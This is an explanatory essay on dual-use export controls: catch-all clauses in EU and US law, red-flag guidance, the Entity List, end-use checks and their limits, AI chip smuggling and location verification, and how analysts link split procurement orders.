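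Exyte and Bosch disclosed their own violations after the event, and some penalty is reasonable. Otherwise a firm could make an illegal sale, confess later and keep the profit. Somers and the electronics firm in the Bohmerwald case warned about a customer while officials could still act. Prosecuting a firm that gives such a warning may secure one conviction but discourage many later warnings. Under complete immunity, however, a firm could send officials a vague note about a customer and then ship whatever it liked. A fairer test might be how much the firm told officials and whether it followed their advice, and Somers would have done well on both.

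### Evidence about states of mind

Almost everyone who has described what the suppliers knew had a stake in the answer. Firms under investigation had reason to plead ignorance. Middlemen could hope for lighter treatment if they named others, and governments had reason to protect their national companies and their own reputations.

Documents from before an investigation are usually more reliable. In Karni's emails, for example, Khan asks him not to disclose the final destination, and Karni replies "WILL DO" when Khan later asks him to find another source. MI5's 1988 note of Somers's suspicions is another example.

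Investigators can use a supplier's files to prove knowledge or suspicion much more easily than ignorance. Someone who suspects nothing has no reason to write that down, and a manager who prefers not to know may leave no record either. It is easier to establish whether a firm asked about the end use, whether it checked the customer, and what it did with the answers.

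## What does a catch-all clause catch?

Under a catch-all clause, whether an order needs a licence can depend on what the seller knows about it. The test is the item's purpose and buyer rather than the item itself, so an unlisted steel tube might need no licence if it is going to a brewery but need one if it is going to a missile factory.

Under a catch-all clause, British officials in the 1970s could have required a licence for Emerson's inverters without first adding inverters to the control list.

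The clause is weaker against a well-divided order, because somebody still has to know or suspect what the goods are for.

### Rabta, Iraq and the first clauses

In the 1980s Libya built a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, and described it as a pharmaceutical factory. The main contractor, the West German company Imhausen-Chemie, used a supposed project in Hong Kong to hide where the plant was going. Pumps, valves and pipes are much the same whether a plant makes medicines or poison gas, so a control list was of limited use against such a project. The affair publicly embarrassed the West German government in January 1989. In 1990 a court sentenced the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison.

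Germany tightened its export law in several steps, partly under pressure from discoveries about German sales to Iraq. By 1991 its rules included a catch-all clause, which required a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were for weapons production in certain countries.

US President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative in December 1990, during the crisis over Kuwait. Rules that the Commerce Department issued in 1991 required a licence for any item that the exporter knew or had reason to know was for missiles or for chemical or biological weapons. The department could also require a licence by warning the exporter. A similar rule already covered nuclear uses, but Commerce had still told Consarc that its furnace for Iraq needed no licence.

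The European Union included a catch-all clause in its first common regulation on dual-use exports, adopted in December 1994. Goods by then moved freely between member states, so a buyer could have avoided a strict rule in one country by exporting from a neighbour with a looser one. The clause at first covered only weapons of mass destruction and missiles. A new regulation in 2000 added military uses in countries under an arms embargo.

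The international supplier groups were slower to adopt catch-all clauses. The Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological goods, added one to its guidelines in 2002, and the Missile Technology Control Regime followed in 2003. The Nuclear Suppliers Group added one in May 2004, three months after Khan's confession and twelve years after agreeing on its dual-use list.

### What an EU exporter has to know

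Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) now governs unlisted dual-use items. It covers items for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and the missiles that could deliver them, items for military use in a country under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported military goods. The military-use provision includes unfinished products for an arms factory, which older controls tended to miss. But without an embargo, Article 4 does not cover an unlisted machine for an ordinary tank factory. Iraq was under no such embargo when the supergun enquiries reached British officials in 1988.

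An exporter needs an authorisation, the EU's word for a licence, if the national authority informs it that the goods "are or may be intended, in their entirety or in part", for one of these uses. This applies even if the buyer has completely deceived the exporter, for whom the notice may be the first sign of a problem. A notice could therefore stop even a perfectly divided order, but only if the authority hears about the sale in time.

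If the exporter is itself aware that the goods are intended for one of these uses, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. The wording is narrower here, because the exporter must be aware that the goods "are" intended for the use, and knowing that they might be is not enough. "Aware" is not among the 22 terms that the regulation defines. A parallel clause on surveillance equipment refers to what an exporter is aware of "according to its due diligence findings", which implies that the exporter has made checks, but Article 4 has no such phrase.

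Member states may go further and require an authorisation when the exporter has grounds for suspecting that the goods are or may be intended for such a use. This threshold is much lower, since suspicion of a possible use is enough. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (May 2026) lists the states that have adopted this test.

| Suspicion test | Member states |
|---|---|
| Adopted | Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden |
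| Adopted in part | Belgium (the Flemish and Walloon regions) |
| Not adopted | Cyprus, Estonia, France, Germany, Greece, Malta, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal, Slovakia, Spain |

The states without it include Germany, whose firms supplied both Rabta and Iraq, and the Netherlands, where Khan stole his centrifuge designs. In those countries, an exporter with suspicions but no actual knowledge has no duty under Article 4 to report them unless the authority contacts it first.

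### What counts as knowledge in the United States

American law has no separate suspicion test but defines knowledge broadly. eCFR's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, the current nuclear rule, requires a firm to get a licence to export any item subject to the regulations if the firm knows that the item will be used, directly or indirectly, in nuclear explosive work or certain other nuclear activities. Some countries are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, can also tell a firm that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk. A firm that knows about the use must apply even without this notice.

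BIS's definition of "know" includes "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, so a firm can "know" something that nobody has told it outright. Officials can infer that awareness from evidence that a person consciously disregarded known facts or wilfully avoided learning them. The nuclear rule used to read "know or have reason to know". According to a footnote in BIS's *§ 744.2 Restrictions on certain nuclear end-uses*, shortening this to "know" did not reduce anyone's responsibilities.

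BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* sets out how an exporter should behave under this standard. Without a red flag, the exporter may generally rely on what the customer tells it and has no duty to check. A red flag creates a duty to ask about the end use, the end user or the destination. The exporter may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag; otherwise it should drop the sale or give BIS all the relevant information and wait.

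Many of the official red flags are common sense. A customer may be reluctant to discuss the end use, offer cash for something very expensive, or want a product without knowing what it does. A small bakery may order several sophisticated lasers. Another red flag is an order for enough military spare parts to service a hundred vehicles or other systems in a country known to have two. Comparing the quantity ordered with the buyer's need would also have helped with the spark gaps supposedly meant for the hospital in Soweto. Other entries, added since 2023, deal with advanced computer chips, and one concerns computing services for training AI models.

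The red flags are guidance, and the supplement states that it does not change or interpret the regulations. The flags still matter in law because a firm that ignores one gives officials evidence of the disregard described in the definition of knowledge.

A test based on knowledge gives firms a reason to avoid learning anything suspicious. Under the heading "Do not self-blind", BIS says that a company must not, for example, tell its sales staff to stop customers from discussing the end use. Such a policy would not protect the company from liability, and officials would usually treat it as an aggravating factor. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole firm, so a manager gains little by leaving a suspicion with the employee who took the call.

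SCOPE was a Malaysian company, but its case shows where this rule would be hard to apply. Under the American guidance, its managers would have been at fault for not asking about the centrifuge parts only if there was a red flag. Tinner's practice of taking back every drawing might have counted as one.

### Steel tubes for an unfamiliar trader

Suppose a small firm makes plain steel tubes that are on no control list. A trading company that is new to the firm orders 200 of them for a chemical plant abroad. The destination is not exempt from the American nuclear rule, and no authority has warned the firm about the order. Getting orders from unfamiliar companies is normal, so the firm has no particular reason to worry yet.

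The trader is then reluctant to name the plant. In the United States this is a red flag, and the firm has to ask why. The trader may fear that the firm will approach the plant directly to avoid paying the commission. If the trader gives the name in confidence, and the plant exists and plausibly needs such tubes, the firm can ship them.

In the EU, the same reluctance would not make the firm aware of a weapons use, and it probably would not give grounds for suspecting one, since traders often protect their customers' names. The regulation does not define "grounds for suspecting", so a cautious Swedish firm might ask its authority anyway. A German firm would have no duty to ask.

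Now suppose the trader also declines the testing included in the price, and the delivery address belongs to a freight forwarder, a company that only arranges transport. Both facts could have innocent explanations, since the plant may have its own inspectors and the forwarder may be combining several loads. But the firm no longer knows who will use the tubes or where they will go, and it has lost a normal opportunity to learn how they will be used.

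An American firm would have to look into all three facts. If the answers were evasive, it should stop or apply to BIS. If it shipped the tubes and they reached a secret centrifuge plant, BIS could use the unanswered questions as evidence of knowledge. The firm would have a respectable defence, though I would not want to rely on it. All three facts suggest secrecy and none suggests centrifuges, so the firm might have seen a high probability that the trader was hiding something without seeing a high probability of nuclear use.

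The result in Europe would depend on the country. In Sweden or Italy, the three facts together might well be grounds for suspicion, so the firm would need an authorisation. In Germany or France, the firm would still not be aware of a weapons use, so under Article 4 it could probably ship the tubes without telling anyone, though that would be unwise.

Counting odd facts is only a rough guide. One fact about what the goods are for, such as a delivery address shared with a missile manufacturer, should worry the firm more than three signs of ordinary commercial secrecy. If the trader had named a real plant, accepted the tests and had the tubes delivered to a factory, neither legal system's test for exporters would have applied. Only an official who knew something about that factory could have stopped the sale.

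### How often governments use these powers

Public figures give only a rough idea of how much the clause catches. In the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), which covers 2024, the category "Other/non-listed items" accounts for €3.2 billion, or 9 percent of the value of individual licences. That figure includes more than catch-all controls, because the category also covers other goods and governments can control unlisted items under other powers.

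Value is a poor guide to risk, because one large, harmless contract can outweigh many small ones, and Iraq deliberately kept some of its orders small. The number of refusals might be more informative, but the 487 that member states reported for 2024 include refusals for listed items. The refused exports were worth €0.2 billion, against €77.6 billion of authorised dual-use trade. Member states also reported 270 infringements of the export rules, up from 192 in 2023, but that count isn't limited to catch-all cases either.

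Licensing figures also leave out sales that firms abandon. A tube maker that turns away the secretive trader never applies for a licence, so the clause may have prevented a sale that the figures don't record. No one knows how many such cases there are.

### What exporters object to

A control list can be hard to interpret, but it gives an exporter something to measure. Under a catch-all clause, two honest firms can look at the same order and reach different conclusions, and an official who already knows what happened to the goods will judge which firm was right.

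BIS tried to reduce this uncertainty in October 2004. It proposed defining knowledge by what a reasonable person would have concluded, and creating a safe harbour to protect exporters that followed certain steps. The BIS (2004) proposal would also have removed the statement that the red-flag guidance does not change or interpret the regulations. That statement remains, and the definition of knowledge still refers to a high probability. A firm that follows the guidance today can show that it was careful, but it is not guaranteed protection.

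The American standard is arguably less vague than it looks. According to NYU Compliance and Enforcement, it has been in the export rules since 1996 and uses the same concept as the US law against bribing foreign officials, which the government has enforced for decades. Some vagueness is also useful, because if the law required a licence after exactly three red flags, a careful buyer would show only two. A firm in doubt can ask the authority, although this takes time and the firm may lose the order.

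The differences between countries are harder to defend. A firm in Austria may need an authorisation when a competitor in Germany, with the same suspicions about the same customer, does not. This is unfair to the Austrian firm, and it allows a buyer who faces too many questions in one country to try the other. The regulation's preamble calls for harmonised conditions, where appropriate, to avoid distorting competition.

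According to the Official Journal of the European Union, 15 states have extended their controls on brokers, who arrange sales between countries outside the EU, to unlisted items. Spain and the Netherlands are among them but have not adopted the suspicion test for exporters, while Denmark has adopted the test but not the wider brokering controls. A buyer working through several intermediaries could therefore find that the same country has stricter rules for brokers than for exporters, or the reverse.

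The other parts of Article 4 apply across the EU. Germany can still send a notice to an exporter, and a country that imposes an authorisation requirement normally has to give the others relevant information about the goods and the end user. These rules help once one authority has identified the buyer, but they help less with the first suspicious order, which the authority may hear about only if the exporter reports it. The differences between countries may narrow, as the European Commission (2026) began evaluating the regulation in June and planned to consult companies and national authorities in July.

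Small firms have the more practical complaint that they lack the staff for these checks. A large exporter can employ people to check customers, but a workshop owner may have to do it alongside other work. Under the regulation's preamble, compliance programmes should take account of a firm's size, and small and medium-sized companies are to receive guidance. The basic American duty is also fairly modest, since a firm only has to act on red flags in the information it receives.

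Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because covert programmes have often bought from firms as small as SCOPE. It would probably be better to make it easy for small firms to ask whether they need a licence, with an official who replies quickly and can confirm when none is necessary.

### Naming the buyer

A government can spare exporters some of this guesswork by publishing the names of buyers it distrusts. The main American example is the Entity List, which BIS created in February 1997 because of concerns about nuclear proliferation and later widened to cover other threats to national security and foreign policy. According to the rule on affiliates in the Federal Register (2025), officials can list a company only if they have reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that it has been involved in activities that pose such threats or that there is a significant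 risk it will become involved. A committee from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one.

Exporters then need a licence to send the company goods that would not otherwise require one, in some cases including everything subject to the American rules. The seller has to recognise the customer instead of guessing what an ordinary tube is for, but a customer can change its name or set up another company.

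Until September 2025, the restrictions covered a listed company's branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. BIS had to find each new subsidiary and add it by name, and by then the owner might have formed another. The old approach also allowed listed companies to deceive exporters who had checked the list properly.

On 29 September 2025 BIS introduced its affiliates rule, which automatically extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they held, directly or indirectly, a combined stake of at least 50 percent. If one listed company owns 35 percent of a firm and another owns 15 percent, the rule covers that firm and any company of which it owns at least half. The stricter of the two owners' restrictions applies. The rule adds up ownership much as other rules add up related orders or bank deposits.

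BIS wrote that the rule also created "an affirmative duty to determine the ownership" of the other parties to a sale, and that exporters could be liable even for an honest mistake. If a seller knew that a customer had a listed owner but could not establish the size of the owner's share, it had to resolve the question, find an applicable exception or apply for a licence. A listed owner's significant minority share in a customer, or directors in common with a listed company, became a red flag.

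BIS admitted that this could take more time and money than checking names against a list, especially where ownership records are poor. But it said companies should already be doing the same analysis for the Treasury Department, which has long used a 50 percent rule for financial sanctions. That is a reasonable answer for a bank or a large manufacturer, but a workshop with a few foreign customers may never have checked who owns them.

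The rule would not have caught every hidden owner either. Al Arabi's half share of H+H Metalform would have just met the threshold, but it stayed secret for years, and an exporter checking public records would presumably not have found it. An ownership test would also miss a front company that belongs on paper to a friend or a lawyer.

The affiliates rule was in force for only six weeks before BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, after which it was to return automatically (Federal Register, 2025). BIS expected to receive 245 fewer licence applications during the suspension, a small number given that the rule might require a great many exporters to check who owns their customers.

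The rule did not return as planned, because BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. The document gives no policy reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension with the trade truce between the United States and China. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China matched this by extending the suspension of its own controls on 16 American entities for two months. In early December 2026, an American exporter therefore has to check whether a customer is on the Entity List, but a separate, unlisted company does not fall under the restrictions merely because its owner is listed.

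## What can an end-use check find out?

An end-use check is an official inquiry or visit to confirm who is using an export and for what. A seller can look up a customer on the Entity List from the office, but someone has to travel to see whether the customer's factory exists and whether the goods are in it. Officials make a pre-licence check while deciding on an application, and it mainly concerns the buyer. They make a post-shipment check after delivery, when they can inspect the goods.

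An end-use visit can reveal that a buyer does not exist or that an item is missing. It is much less likely to show what a real company will do with a machine that is where it should be.

### Checking one buyer before and after

Suppose an American firm applies for a licence to sell an importer in India thermal imaging cameras, which can be used to inspect power lines or watch enemy troops. This example is adapted from *Export Controls* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Commerce Department reviews the application with the Defense, State and Energy Departments, and can order a pre-licence check if there are doubts about the importer.

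The visitor is usually an export control officer whom the Commerce Department posts to an American embassy. There are no cameras to inspect yet, so the officer has to judge from the premises and the answers given whether this is a real business with a use for the cameras. If doubts remain, the departments can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a ban on military use.

After the cameras have been exported, a BIS specialist may select the shipment for a second check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) describes how specialists search millions of shipping records for risky goods, buyers and destinations. They can also choose exports that needed no licence, which matters for split orders because an unlisted part normally gets no pre-licence check.

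The specialist asks the exporter for the invoice, the shipping papers and, if possible, photographs of the goods. The specialist also notifies the company, its government or both. At the site, the officer checks whether the goods are there, whether the whole shipment is accounted for and whether the company is using it as the licence states. In its guidelines, Commerce also tells officers to look for evasive answers and signs of impropriety.

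BIS then rates the check "favourable" if the buyer is complying, or "unfavourable" if there are signs of misuse or diversion. The rating is "unverified" if the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company or it refused entry.

An unfavourable or unverified rating puts the buyer on an internal watch list, so that officials examine later licence applications more closely. If the rating is unfavourable, specialists must also open a preliminary investigation. If it is unverified, they can nominate the buyer for the public Unverified List, which warns other exporters. None of this automatically stops the buyer from importing. A senior Commerce official told GAO that an unfavourable check was the opinion of two individuals, whereas several departments agree on a licensing decision.

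### The latest figures

The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a licence decision. In the other 1,786 cases the goods had already shipped, so an officer could discover a diversion but not prevent it.

The annual report does not show how many of these checks were unfavourable. The best recent substitute is the inspector general's count of 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. BIS cited a failure rate of almost 20 percent as evidence that its checks work, but that rate includes unverified results as well as unfavourable ones.

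The State Department runs a separate programme, Blue Lantern, for exports of defence equipment. In fiscal year 2025 it began more than 390 checks in 82 countries and closed more than 350, according to *Defense export checks find compliance improvements*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Of the closed checks, 27 percent were unfavourable, down from more than a third the year before.

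| Checks | Fiscal years | Number | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, all countries | 2025 | 1,840 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Commerce, Russia and Belarus | 2022–23 | 676 | 38 (6%) | 94 (14%) |
| State, Blue Lantern | 2025 | Over 350 closed | 27% | Included in unfavourable |

The two departments' figures are not directly comparable. The most common reason for an unfavourable Blue Lantern result was a refusal to cooperate, with 55 cases, and Commerce would normally call such a check unverified. In another 20 cases State could not confirm that the buyer had ordered or received the goods, and in nine it could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Five cases involved inadequate storage, which fails the check but does not necessarily mean that the company diverted anything.

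Regional figures are even harder to interpret. In South and Central Asia, the share of unfavourable checks rose from 17 to 50 percent in a year, but the region accounted for only 4 percent of the checks begun, or about 16 cases. A few difficult companies could explain most of that increase.

### Why these are not diversion rates

Officials choose shipments to check because they look risky, so the failure rate they report can overstate how often buyers divert goods in trade as a whole. Suppose buyers divert 100 of 10,000 shipments, or 1 percent. If specialists pick 200 shipments that include 40 of the diverted ones, and officers recognise all 40, the reported failure rate will be 20 percent. Better selection would raise that figure further, even though the overall diversion rate would still be 1 percent.

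Errors during visits distort the figure in the other direction, because a well-prepared deception results in a favourable rating. Nobody knows how often this happens.

Specialists also choose shipments too inconsistently for the failure rate to be a reliable measure of change. The inspector general's staff found that one specialist searched a year of transactions and another up to five years. Most of those they interviewed did not know or use the bureau's main guide to choosing cases. If the failure rate falls, buyers may be behaving better, or a different specialist may be choosing the shipments.

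A random sample would give a fairer estimate of diversion, at least of the kind officers can recognise, but it would also send them to many honest companies. With a diversion rate of 1 percent, officers would find about three cases in 300 random visits. To make those visits, BIS would have to give up a good part of its targeted visits for the year.

### What auditors have found

The 2004 review covered fiscal years 2000 to 2002, when Commerce approved 7,680 licences for countries that worried American officials, including China, India and Russia. Commerce completed post-shipment checks on 428 of them, about 6 percent. Officials rated 82 percent of those checks favourable.

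Some of those ratings were based on little evidence. In 62 favourable cases no agent had seen the item, which might have been somewhere else, used up or built into another product. Agents also carried out 104 of the 428 checks at the importer's office rather than the end user's. In January 2003 they visited a Russian company that had bought thermal cameras for sales demonstrations, and all but one of the cameras were out in the field. The agents relied on what the company told them and gave it a favourable rating.

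Nearly all the licences had conditions attached, but only five of the 25 companies that GAO visited or contacted had a copy. In India, the auditors asked one company for its licence conditions, and it produced the sales contract instead. Commerce disputed the conclusion that the checks gave limited assurance. It argued that the auditors had exaggerated the role of checks in enforcing licences, but it broadly accepted their recommendations.

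The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. BIS approved 642 post-shipment checks for 9.35 million exports, about one for every 14,600. The auditors found 99 checks still open in the bureau's system. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, on goods worth $1.75 million. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not submitted the results for approval, and half had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

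BIS accepted both recommendations but objected to the finding that it had not taken adequate action, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement. In its reply to the earlier audit on Russia and Belarus, it also pointed out that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, need no security check. That is a fair objection to measuring checks against all exports, but it does not explain why BIS lost track of checks it had chosen itself.

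Records were also incomplete in the Russia and Belarus cases. For 111 of the 157 checks that auditors examined closely, specialists had not put supporting records into the system. They later supplied documents for 79, but for seven they could find nothing, not even the report of the visit. One buyer was added to the watch list 706 days after BIS closed the check. Such delays especially help a buyer who is placing many orders, because other exporters and licensing officers continue to treat the buyer as an ordinary customer.

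### The limits of a visit

An officer has no right to enter a factory in another country. In the early 2000s China limited the number of checks each year and required Commerce to follow an agreed procedure, and India kept American officials out of some sites until 2003. Russia and Hong Kong did not require notice of checks, although some Russian government bodies wanted to approve visits in advance. David Peters, the head of export enforcement at BIS, told a House hearing in 2026 that he had "not yet seen evidence" that China was blocking requests for extended periods, according to the Lokmat Times.

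Inspectors usually have to make an appointment, even when the host cooperates. Advance notice helps an honest company find its records and the right engineer, but it also gives a dishonest one time to bring the goods back, borrow similar ones or prepare an explanation.

BIS has few officers to make the visits. It had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten places abroad during the period covered by the Russia audit, and a member of Congress still gave the number of officers as 11 at the 2026 hearing. Officers abroad carried out about 88 percent of the 2025 checks, an average of nearly 150 each if there were 11 of them. Congress has provided money for more, but BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025).

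Officers also need to understand the technology they are checking. Over three-quarters of the agents who answered a survey for the 2004 review had no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other technologies that accounted for most of their checks. But before a Commerce check in China in February 2003 on machines for making computer chips, a team of engineers spent a day learning how to tell whether the buyer was complying, and then confirmed that it was.

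An end-use check can still miss a divided order. An officer checking one of the four furnaces that Iraq wanted might have found it at the right address, with staff making artificial limbs as promised. Unlike the seller, the officer could have looked at the rest of the workshop. But Commerce's questions are about the shipment, and the other machines might have been in another building.

### AI chips and the replica servers

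The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These chips are listed goods with a well-known purpose, so a smuggler mainly has to hide the buyer and the destination.

The supply chain makes this easier. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (2026) that a chip may pass from its designer through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the end user. Tavenner's article, *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Feldgoise cautions that such totals are uncertain because investigators know only about the schemes they have detected. On 3 December 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told senators he believed that people were smuggling computers containing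 its chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traces likely routes, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia, using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It also examines who owns an importer that brought in $4.6 billion worth of chips and was already under American scrutiny.

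A criminal case from March 2026 shows how a check can fail even when inspectors visit. Prosecutors accused three people, including a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of its servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. According to the Justice Department, servers worth at least $510 million went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. The defendants allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where one buyer was supposed to be storing its servers, and showed them to Super Micro's compliance staff.

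Fortune (2026) reports that surveillance cameras allegedly filmed one defendant and another person using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Prosecutors say the same replicas later deceived Commerce Department inspectors during a check. If so, the number of machines, their labels and their location all matched what the inspectors expected. The inspectors would probably have learned more by asking someone to switch on a few of the machines than by counting them all.

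An inspector can do that more easily in a working data centre than in a warehouse full of boxes. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026), Nvidia announced in December 2026 that it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the identity and location of its products for BIS audits. Nvidia first offered the software to help customers monitor their own chips. Its value for enforcement will depend on how well it works when a customer tries to give it false data.

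### Chips that report their location

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require advanced AI chips to have security mechanisms before export. These could include regular location checks through a server. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The method that has attracted the most attention relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after ten milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres in total and the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The reply must also prove which chip sent it, or another machine could answer. A slow reply is harder to interpret, because a busy network can delay a signal from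 a nearby chip. The method can therefore confirm that a chip is near a server in Singapore, but a delay alone cannot prove that the chip is in China.

CSET's researchers compared timed signals with satellite positioning, inventory software and inspections in person, by video and by post. They judged that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of them. The result depends on the costs and smuggling patterns they assumed, though they evidently tried a wide range. Feldgoise says the signals have serious limitations and sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up a suspicious result.

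In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said that Nvidia's representatives had responded in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation.

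The feasibility of location verification has better support than a private conversation. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy research institute IAPS, concluded that a software-only version was feasible and relatively cheap. A stronger objection is that the method is untested, because a method can work in a trial and still fail when smugglers have billions of dollars' worth of servers at stake.

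Another objection is that foreign customers may trust American chips less if the chips report to somebody else. Timing a signal does not require access to the customer's data or programs, which answers part of this concern, but a customer may still worry about what a later version will report.

The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism, "to the maximum extent practicable", and periodic on-site inspections would be one acceptable option. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a data centre might have time to prepare. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the alleged use of replicas supports the point. On 18 November 2026 the bill was still part of negotiations over the annual defence bill.

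A chip's location is also only a limited guide to how it is used. Tech Policy Press' *Why tracking the location of AI chips is a mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Supporters of tracking can reply that a chip in the wrong country is still a valuable lead, and that an officer could visit sites where the signals look wrong, but neither measure would catch the chip that stays in Singapore. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule on remote access to computing, arguing that buyers could otherwise get around the restrictions by using data centres in third countries.

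## Who can put the pieces together?

If an end-use check misses a split order, someone may still detect it by combining records that mean little separately, such as an order for a lathe, an enquiry about a furnace and a refused licence in a third country. Several institutions try to do this, and their success depends largely on whether they can tell that the purchases have the same buyer.

### A million buyers

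Suppose that 1,000,000 organisations buy industrial goods and that 100 of them are weapons programmes. Analysts are watching five ordinary parts. Ninety percent of the programmes and 18 percent of the civil buyers want any given part. Suppose also that the choices are independent within each group, so that an organisation that wants one part is no more likely than others in its group to want another.

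About 180,000 buyers want the first part, and only 90 of them are weapons programmes. Nobody could investigate so many buyers to find so few programmes. If analysts keep only the buyers who also want the second part, they miss nine programmes but rule out more than four-fifths of the civil buyers.

| Parts matched | Buyers flagged | Programmes among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180,072 | 90 | 0.05% |
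| 2 | 32,478 | 81 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 5,904 | 73 | 1.2% |
| 4 | 1,115 | 66 | 6% |
| 5 | 248 | 59 | 24% |

A programme is five times as likely as a civil buyer to want any one part, so each match multiplies the odds that a buyer is a programme by five. The odds start at 1 to 9,999. Five matches multiply them by 3,125, to about 1 to 3.2, a probability of 24 percent, even if none of the parts is suspicious on its own.

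The method still misses 41 programmes, because each did without at least one of the five parts or perhaps made it at home. If analysts required any four of the five parts instead, they would catch 92 programmes but flag about 4,600 buyers, only 2 percent of which would be programmes.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is probably wrong for civil buyers. A car factory that needs a precision lathe is likely to need furnaces and measuring instruments too. In an extreme case, a fifth of civil buyers might be engineering firms that each have a 90 percent chance of wanting any given part, while the rest want none of the parts. Since 18 percent of civil buyers would still want each part, the list for a single part would be as long as before. But a match on all five would now flag about 118,000 buyers, including the same 59 programmes. That is one programme for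 every 2,000 buyers flagged, no better than a match on one part, because the extra matches only pick out engineering firms.

Real trade presumably falls in between. Analysts can improve their chances by tracking parts that no civil industry normally needs together, or by comparing a buyer with others in the same business. They also have to guess the right technology. Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment programme, for example, might have used few of the parts on a centrifuge list.

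### Five names for one buyer

Now suppose that each programme buys each of its five parts through a different front company, and that these companies have no visible connection. No programme appears under one name on all five lists. The search still returns about 189 civil buyers, all of them false alarms. The purchase records are as complete as before, but the analysts no longer know which names belong together, and finding that out becomes their main task.

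Connecting some of a programme's names helps analysts only a little. If they connect three of its five names, its orders still look like those of about 5,800 civil buyers who want the same three parts.

Analysts can also make the mistake of connecting names too freely. Two companies at one address may have the same owner, or they may just rent offices in the same building. If analysts wrongly treat two honest firms as one buyer, the pair has a 33 percent chance of wanting each part and is about twenty times as likely as a single honest firm to want all five.

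### Refusals that governments share

When a government in the Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses a dual-use export, it tells the other members through a denial notice. *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009) explains that these notices should prevent one member from licensing an export that another has denied.

The notices are useful against a buyer who tries several countries for the same listed item. They are less useful against an order for many different parts, because a government can refuse a licence only if somebody has applied for one. Usually nobody applies when the part is unlisted or a salesman has turned down the enquiry. The notices also record only failed purchases, so a government looking for a pattern in them would miss most of what the programme had managed to buy.

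Fitzpatrick therefore proposed that members of the group share their approvals as well as their denials with the IAEA. In 2009, according to Tarvainen, the agency was not even receiving the denials regularly.

Examples of a denial notice exposing a network are hard to find. Public accounts credit infiltration with exposing Khan's Libyan order and an informant with exposing Asher Karni's spark gap deal. The notices may have quietly stopped many sales, but outsiders cannot know how many.

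### The IAEA's trade analysts

Before Libya gave up its programme in December 2003, the IAEA had noticed weak signs of secret nuclear activity there but did not know whether they were important. Tarvainen, who headed the agency's trade analysis unit, writes that the agency had no specific tools for dealing with cross-border networks involving private traders. Its inspectors relied heavily on what each state declared. A state with a secret programme will not declare it, and an honest government may not know what passes through its free-trade zones.

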